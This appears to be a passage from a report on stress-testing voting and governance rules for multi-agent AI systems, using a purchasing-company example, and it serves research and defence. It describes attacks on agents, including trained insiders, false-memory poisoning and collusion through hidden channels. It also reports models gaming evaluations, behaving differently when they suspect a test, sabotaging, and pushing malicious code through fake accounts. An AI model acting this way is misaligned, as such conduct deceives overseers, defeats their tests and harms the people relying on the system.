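Chen proposes turning the results of institutional red-teaming into a safety case. The company sets a maximum acceptable rate for each kind of failure. It then tests every candidate rule with its own models and under its own conditions, and rejects any that exceed a limit. The remaining rules are acceptable only for the models and conditions tested. Chen developed the template for rules about who bears a loss, but it can be adapted to the purchasing vote.

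| Part of the safety case | What it contains | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harm the rule could cause with these agents | The company pays a seller that doesn't exist |
| Claims | Statements that must be true for the rule to be acceptable | The models are the versions tested, and no more than 0.1% of orders go to unchecked sellers |
| Evidence | Results that support the claims | Model checks, 3,000 varied test orders, and attacks by an adaptive red team |
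| Defeaters | Facts that would undermine the argument | Reviewers can exchange messages through the shared memory |
| Monitoring | What the company watches after deployment | Abstentions, late reviews and orders from new sellers |
| Retest triggers | Changes that end the approval | A new model, prompt, voting rule or budget |

The defeaters are especially useful because each one suggests another test. Chen's list includes hidden communication, collusion, larger groups of colluding agents, and differences between the trial and the real deployment. If the company lists messages passed through the shared memory as a defeater, it can give one reviewer a harmless code word and check whether another reviewer repeats it.

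Chen's procedure compares the estimated failure rate with the limit, which is too lenient when there are few runs. In Chen's benchmark, each model played each combination of conditions and rule only four to six times. If none of six runs fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 39%. Comparing the upper bound with the limit would prevent a rule from passing just because the company ran too few tests.

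The template also leaves the company to choose its limits and decide how much evidence is enough. Chen does require the company to start again after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the way the agents work together. After a change in resources, the company must at least reassess the conditions. A company that rents its models should therefore fix the exact version in its contract or settings, because an automatic update would replace the reviewers it had tested.

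## How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose the purchasing company thinks there is a 50% chance that its repaired voting rule still has a serious weakness, and the rule then passes a test. If the test had a 90% chance of exposing such a weakness, the chance that one remains falls to about 9%. If the test had only a 20% chance, it falls to 44%, and the company has learned very little. In general,

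chance of a weakness after a pass = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

where p is the chance of a weakness before the test and d is the chance that the test exposes a weakness that exists. The formula assumes that a sound rule always passes. Testers rarely know d, and several common faults in a test make it lower than it looks.

### Saboteurs that didn't sabotage

In 2025, the Equilibria Network, a research group, tested how well three forms of democracy withstand sabotage. Ten agents used imperfect forecasts to decide how to invest a shared pool of resources over 30 rounds. In the direct version, every agent voted on the investments. In the representative version, the agents elected decision-makers. In the liquid version, they could delegate their votes and change delegates according to performance. The researchers instructed some agents to shrink the pool while appearing reasonable, and varied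 the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90%.

The groups broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high. But the saboteurs had drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the result may reflect weak attackers more than good rules. If a simple majority decides, six committed saboteurs out of ten win every vote, so no direct democracy could survive them for long. The researchers presented the experiment as a demonstration of a method, and warned that tests will understate coordinated threats if the red team can't coordinate.

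A tester can check for this problem by running the same attackers against a rule that is already known to be broken. The purchasing company's original voting rule, for example, let an order pass with one yes and two abstentions. If a test insider can't get a bad order past even that rule, its failure against the repaired rule is little evidence that the repair works.

### The same insider before and after training

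Later work has produced much stronger attackers. Ju and colleagues measured how much damage their insider did in debates at each stage of its training, keeping the small model, the honest agents and the questions the same.

| Insider | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained model arguing for a wrong answer | 61.0% |
| After preliminary training | 57.1% |
| After practice against simulated agents | 45.4% |
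| After further training on debates with the real agents | 31.9% |
| The same, choosing the most promising of several drafts | 25.4% |

A tester who used only the untrained model would have measured a loss of 8 percentage points and might have judged the debate rule fairly robust. The full attack caused a loss of 43 points. It needed about 3,000 recorded debates and another 3,000 live ones, which a company could probably generate for its own system.

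Training doesn't always make an attacker stronger. In the earlier study by Sun and colleagues, groups of three suggestible agents agreed in 96% of games without an insider, 82% with a trained one and 72% with one that had only a prompt. The trained insider could only choose a position to insert into a fixed message, while the prompted one wrote its own messages. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference between the two insiders could be luck, but it's a reason to test with more than one kind of attacker.

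An attacker may also use a method that the tester hasn't considered. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested groups of agents running on Gemma4-31B. Existing insider attacks, in which an agent argues for a wrong answer during the discussion, succeeded at most 8.9% of the time. A new attack that first leaves a false record in the group's memory succeeded 87.8% of the time on one set of questions. With GPT-5.4 nano in the same setting, the new attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, although that model was more vulnerable to the old attacks. A company that chose between the two models using only the old tests would have picked the one more vulnerable to the new attack.

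### Agents that suspect a test

Ordinary agents may also behave differently if they think someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

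A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither considering nor believing it shows that the model changed its behaviour. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model considers this in ordinary work. If it did so equally often in both settings, it couldn't use that suspicion to tell them apart.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related distinction between how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion matters. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own audits and reported that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

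Agents may cheat less when they are told they are being tested, and a small experiment gives some idea of how much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one sentence telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

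The wider evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for the word "test" can miss this. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

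Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real project. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks nothing is real.

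Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What suspicion does to a test of a rule

The results of some rule tests don't depend on the agents' motives. If two departments' orders both pass the budget check before either reaches the ledger, the company overspends whether or not the budget reviewer suspects a test. A model checker's results don't depend on motives either, because it doesn't run the agents.

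Agents' suspicion that they are being tested matters when the rule relies on their restraint, as in tests of cheating, collusion or self-interested abstention. It can also distort a comparison between two rules. Suppose agents would overspend in 20% of real tasks under rule A and 5% under rule B. If suspicion prevents nine-tenths of violations under both, the test shows rates of 2% and 0.5%. The ranking is still right, but a company needs many more runs to detect the difference. If rule A looks more like a test than rule B does, suspicion might prevent 95% of violations under A and only half under B. The test then shows 1% for A and 2.5% for B, and the company picks the wrong rule.

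A tester can check for this effect by repeating some runs with an added sentence saying they are a test, as peralice did. If the results change, the agents are sensitive to being tested and the company should distrust a good score. Unchanged results don't rule the effect out, because the agents may already have recognised the test. More realistic tasks also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness were much closer to those in real use when it worked in simulated deployments than when it took handcrafted tests. This gives the purchasing company a reason to replay real orders rather than invent dramatic ones.

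### Five kinds of validity

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure and whether it supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. They call this validity and divide it into five parts.

| Kind of validity | Question | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | The test orders include missing papers as well as forged ones, and busy mornings as well as quiet ones |
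| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or real outcomes? | Sellers that pass the simulated review later deliver the goods |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what the company cares about? | Counting unanimous votes measures agreement, which reviewers can reach without checking anything |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Reviewers that reject invented forgeries also reject real ones |
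| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The company raises its $10,000 limit after a pass, and a fake seller collects more money |

Validity depends on both the test and how people use its result. A simulation might be good enough to show which of two voting rules lets more forgeries through, but too crude to predict how much money the company will lose in a year.

Agents can undermine a test's construct validity by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that seems to have completed a difficult task may only have exploited a flaw in the test environment. If the purchasing test counts an order as checked whenever a reviewer fills in the "register consulted" field, a reviewer can pass without consulting the register.

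Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment, because an agent's decisions depend on everything that has happened to it so far. Agents may behave differently after several rounds of messages, which no single prompt would reveal. But simulations tend to have fewer tools, tidier documents and less time for agents to adapt to one another than real systems do. Even a detailed simulation that resembles purchasing departments in general can have the wrong mix of sellers, requests and delays for this company.

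To allow for such gaps, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger for a less trustworthy simulation. This doesn't work if the simulation shows no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. The company could instead apply the factor to the statistical upper bound. With a bound of 1% and a factor of 5, it would plan for a failure rate of up to 5%. It would still have to guess the factor until it had real results to compare with the simulated ones.

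Even a pilot with real orders can give misleading results. People often supervise a pilot more closely than they will the full system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. If an employee notices that two agents are waiting for each other and restarts one, the pilot counts as a success.

### New wording, new models and more agents

Reid and colleagues argue that changing an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. They recommend rewording prompts without changing their meaning and checking whether the group's behaviour changes. Some weaknesses remain after rewording. When Ju and colleagues paraphrased the honest agents' prompts, their insider remained nearly as effective, so a company couldn't rely on rewording as a defence.

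Test results also go out of date, because each new model creates a new population of agents that may behave differently. A tester who had shown that announcing a test barely affected Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2. Updates can make behaviour better or worse. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have the same problem, though AISI cautions that it tested few scenarios. The purchasing company can keep its own models at the same version, but it can't stop a dishonest seller from switching to a better one. A rule that passed against last year's attackers therefore needs to be tested with new attacks, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

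Small trials can miss failures that depend on the number of agents. Suppose the company overspends only when two departments order at nearly the same moment, and each pair of departments has a 0.1% chance of doing so on a working day. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of departments.

| Departments | Pairs | Chance of at least one collision in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
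| 4 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 190 | 17.3% |

A pilot with two departments would have only about a 6% chance of a collision in 60 working days, while the full system would average nearly one a week. These figures assume that each pair of departments is independent of the others. A longer pilot would help, but simulating 20 departments ordering together would be quicker. Reid and colleagues recommend increasing the number of agents step by step to look for a point where the group's behaviour changes abruptly.

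### Finding a failure and ruling one out

A defender of stress testing can reply that a test can be useful without predicting failure rates. If the company requires that no order ever go to an unchecked seller, one reproducible case of an order reaching such a seller is enough to reject the rule. The tester doesn't need a representative sample of orders or an estimate of how often sellers forget their papers. The result also holds if the test used a weak attacker, because a stronger attacker that can do the same things will also defeat the rule.

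This is a good reply, but the failure still has to be possible in the real system. If a simulated seller bribes a reviewer through a message channel that real sellers can't use, the test has found a fault in the simulation. The tester should also repeat the run, because a language model may give a strange answer once and never again. The tester should then try to trace the failure to the rule. For the purchasing vote, the tester could do this by replaying the same order and changing only how abstentions are treated.

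One failure isn't always enough to reject a rule. If the company tolerates one bad order in a thousand, a single bad order doesn't show that the rule exceeds that limit. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every reasonable deterministic voting rule for three or more options sometimes lets a voter gain by lying, so rejecting rules for one profitable lie would exclude them all. The company has to compare how often the alternatives fail and how much harm those failures do, which requires realistic tests.

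Ruling out a failure requires evidence about all the cases the tester didn't see. Model checking and proofs can provide this for the rules, but not for the agents' judgment. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence for failures of judgment as evidence that there are none. They consider attacks and deliberate faults a better way to look for rare failures than repeating ordinary runs.

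The company can also plant weaknesses to estimate how many its tests catch. Suppose it secretly adds ten different flaws to the rules and the testers find nine. That suggests a detection rate of roughly 90% for flaws like those, although ten is a small sample. The result is much weaker evidence about flaws that nobody thought to plant, such as the false memories that defeated Gemma4-31B.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. A company can still make a precise claim about what it has tested. For example, it could say that an insider with one vote, access to old reviews and training on 3,000 of them failed to get a bad order through in 500 attempts against a named version of the reviewers. If someone later builds a better insider or changes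 the reviewers, readers can see which part of the claim no longer applies.

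## Who can test the rules when agents belong to different organisations?

The purchasing company can replay old orders and change its rules freely because it controls every agent in the vote. It loses some of that control once a seller uses its own agent to respond. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance any two interacting agents are certain to share.

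| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the rules? | The organisation sees all of them | Each member sees the shared rules and its own | Each organisation sees its own rules and any public standards |
| Who can run a test? | The organisation, on the complete system | The members together, if they have agreed to | Each organisation, on its own agents only |
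| Who can change a rule? | The organisation | The members or a platform's operator for shared rules, each member for its own | Each organisation for its own; public standards depend on voluntary adoption |
| Who can stop the system? | The organisation | Each member can withdraw its agents, and an operator may be able to suspend others | Nobody |

The manager and the three reviewers belong in the left-hand column. Renting their models from an AI vendor doesn't change that, because Reid and colleagues treat the renter and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But the system already interacts with agents outside the company when the supplier reviewer asks the credit agency's agent for a report, and when a seller's staff hand their e-mail over to an agent, which the company may not notice.

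### A marketplace with shared rules

Suppose the company joins an online marketplace where its manager agent negotiates with sellers' agents under the operator's terms. Reid and colleagues report that Walmart already uses agents made by the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

The company can still test its voting rule alone, but it can't fully test the negotiation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026, using a form that both sides accept. The buyer's agent means 7 March, but a supplier's agent could read it as 3 July, even if each agent had passed its own company's tests.

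Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared agreement could oblige members to test their agents together in a sandbox and share the results. Without such an agreement, the company can build stand-in sellers, for example from copies of its own agent. Those copies would probably read the date the same way the manager does, so the test would pass but the real order would still go wrong.

Joint tests can also miss collusion, because sellers that plan to raise prices together have no reason to do so while buyers are watching. The marketplace's operator can get better evidence from live trading, because it sees every seller's prices, whereas the company sees only the quotations it receives. The operator can also suspend agents whose prices rise together. But an operator that earns a commission on each sale may not want to look for collusion.

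When a joint test fails, each company holds only part of the record. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each company digitally signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to one account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the action happened.

The company can stop its own agents at any time, but it can't cancel a deal a seller has accepted. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent doesn't recheck the limit and agrees to a price above it. The buyer then has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel, but only the operator could add one.

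### Buying from strangers

If the manager looks for sellers on the open internet, it may not know who runs the agents it meets, or whether three quotations come from three different sellers. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which investigators could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

The company could limit what a stranger can do, for example by accepting quotations only as data in a fixed format and buying only from sellers that a person has approved. Or it could give its agents more freedom and rely on voluntary public systems for checking identity and reputation. The technical standards for identity are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues credentials to agents.

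The company can hire a red team to play a hostile seller. This tests the company's defences but reveals little about how the wider market will behave. The results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals but six months later competes with dozens, whose strategies have adapted.

Stopping a failure is also harder on the open internet. If someone tampers with a popular tool in a public registry, the harmful instructions can reach agents at many companies that have no dealings with one another. The registry can withdraw the tool, and each company can disconnect its own agents, but nobody can halt all the affected agents. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading, but Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought operators together to build an equivalent for agents, and that it is unclear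 what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

### What the agent protocols leave out

Companies could test shared rules more easily if their agents expressed votes and objections in the same format. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checks five protocols against six requirements.

| Requirement | What the protocol must define |
|---|---|
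| Membership | How agents join a group, leave it and receive roles |
| Deliberation | How members take turns, challenge claims and respond |
| Voting | How preferences become a decision, including rounds and the minimum number of voters |
| Dissent | How minority positions stay in the record of the decision |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person |
| Audit | A log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision |

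A protocol earned 2 points for each requirement its specification fully defined, 1 for each it partly covered and 0 for each it didn't address. The comparison describes the specifications as they stood in June 2026.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Requirements partly met | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Finding agents and delegating tasks to them | Membership | 1 |
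| ACP | Exchanging structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 (a draft) | Recording identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully met any requirement, and none addressed voting, dissent or human escalation. Some scores are debatable. MCP lets a tool ask a person for input during a task, but it got no points for escalation because it doesn't define when a group's decision should go to a human. The only reason ERC-8004 got a point for audit is that blockchain records are hard to alter. Changing a score by one point wouldn't change the overall finding.

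A stronger objection is that these rules may not belong in the protocols. E-mail isn't expected to count votes, and the purchasing company already counts its own in ordinary software. Kang and Diponegoro largely agree. They want a separate governance layer above the existing protocols, and they accept that companies can build working systems without one. They argue for a common layer because each company would otherwise have to build its own version, and one company's tools couldn't interpret or check another's votes. A2A allows extensions that could carry such rules, but they found that nobody had proposed one. They estimated that the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months.

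A common layer would add little for a company that runs every agent itself, but in a marketplace it would let members run the same test on one another's systems. A common format doesn't make a rule safe, however. In an example from Kang and Diponegoro, five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements, and the decision goes to a human if their average confidence falls below 0.6. If four agents have a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.1, the average is 0.74, so no human sees the case despite the fifth agent's very low confidence. If a standard included that threshold, every company that adopted it would have the same weakness. It would be safer to standardise the messages and let each group choose and test its own threshold.

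The six requirements also leave out some rules that can fail. Kang and Diponegoro treat the division of resources as a result of governance, not part of it, so a protocol with a perfect score could still let four departments overspend a shared budget.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, but its guidelines will be voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. In the spring, NIST collected comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

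Security guidance for groups of agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) NIST plans to cover five uses, including multi-agent systems, but in October the project's page had a draft outline only for predictive AI.

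OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, lists the top ten risks for agentic applications in 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend the list as guidance for single agents, but they also draw on it for threats between agents. In one, an attacker could exploit words that two organisations' agents understand differently. For example, a dishonest supplier could deliberately choose an ambiguous date. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's additions to OWASP's separate guide for multi-agent systems cover more threats of this kind. These lists help a tester decide what to try, but they don't give a company permission to test another company's agents.

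### Do audit duties cover interactions?

Audit requirements tend to apply to one organisation at a time. Kang and Diponegoro cite US banking guidance, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act as sources of requirements for auditability and human oversight. All three address organisations and the models or AI systems they develop or use. An auditor could ask how a company's agents deal with outsiders, but that wouldn't give them access to the outsiders' agents.

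Bank supervision has the same limit. OCC (2026), a framework from the US regulator of national banks, guides examiners in evaluating a bank's use of AI, including agents. Its 16 components include testing, internal audit and risks from vendors, but none specifically covers interactions among agents. Two banks could each satisfy an examiner even if their payment agents fail when dealing with each other.

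US guidance on AI incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), recommends that organisations limit communication among agents to intended channels, red-team their controls before using them, and work with independent auditors. However, the practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

The guidance's definition of an incident also excludes many failures of rules. It covers only cases where an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that compromises the operator's policies or controls. When the purchasing company's manager buys from an unchecked seller after one yes vote and two abstentions, it is following its instructions. The company could therefore lose money without having an incident to report.

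None of these documents creates a duty to audit a system that spans several organisations. For now, it is more practical to require such audits by contract. A marketplace, for example, could make joint tests a condition of membership and let an outside auditor see every member's results.

### Publishing a failure without helping attackers

A company that finds a weakness in its rules may be able to help others with the same weakness, but it has little incentive to tell them. Reid and colleagues say that public databases mostly record harms that are already public, and that concern for reputation discourages companies from reporting more. The failures that companies catch internally would often be more useful to other testers.

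Publishing flaws matters more for rules than for most software. A software maker can usually send a fix to all its customers, but a hundred companies may have written the same faulty voting rule independently, and nobody has a list of them. However, describing a faulty rule can reveal the whole attack. For example, a dishonest seller who learns that abstentions don't block an order knows to leave out its registration papers to cause an abstention.

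Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how quickly companies repair the rule. Suppose 100 companies use the same flawed rule. Without publication, attackers who discover the flaw themselves succeed once a month, or 24 times in two years. After publication, attackers succeed each month against 5% of the companies that are still exposed. If half of the exposed companies repair the rule each month, about 10 attacks succeed in total. If only a tenth do, about 46 succeed in two years, nearly twice as many as without publication.

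Warning companies privately first can reduce the harm. In the same example, suppose the discoverer spends three months warning 80 of the companies, and all 80 repair the rule before publication. Even if the others repair it at the slower rate, only about 12 attacks succeed in two years.

Private warnings about a flaw are easiest to send in a marketplace, where the operator knows the members. But some members are sellers who could exploit the flaw, so the operator should warn the buyers first. The open internet has no membership list, so a public warning may be the only way to reach most of the companies at risk.

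NIST, NSA and CISA's practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. However, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists information sharing and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

A company could publish different amounts of detail for different failures. For a trained insider, it could report how much damage the insider did and which defence worked, without releasing the model or its messages. For the abstention rule, any useful description reveals the attack, so the company should first repair its own rule and warn the companies it can identify. It could then publish the flaw, the repair and a test that uses invented orders.
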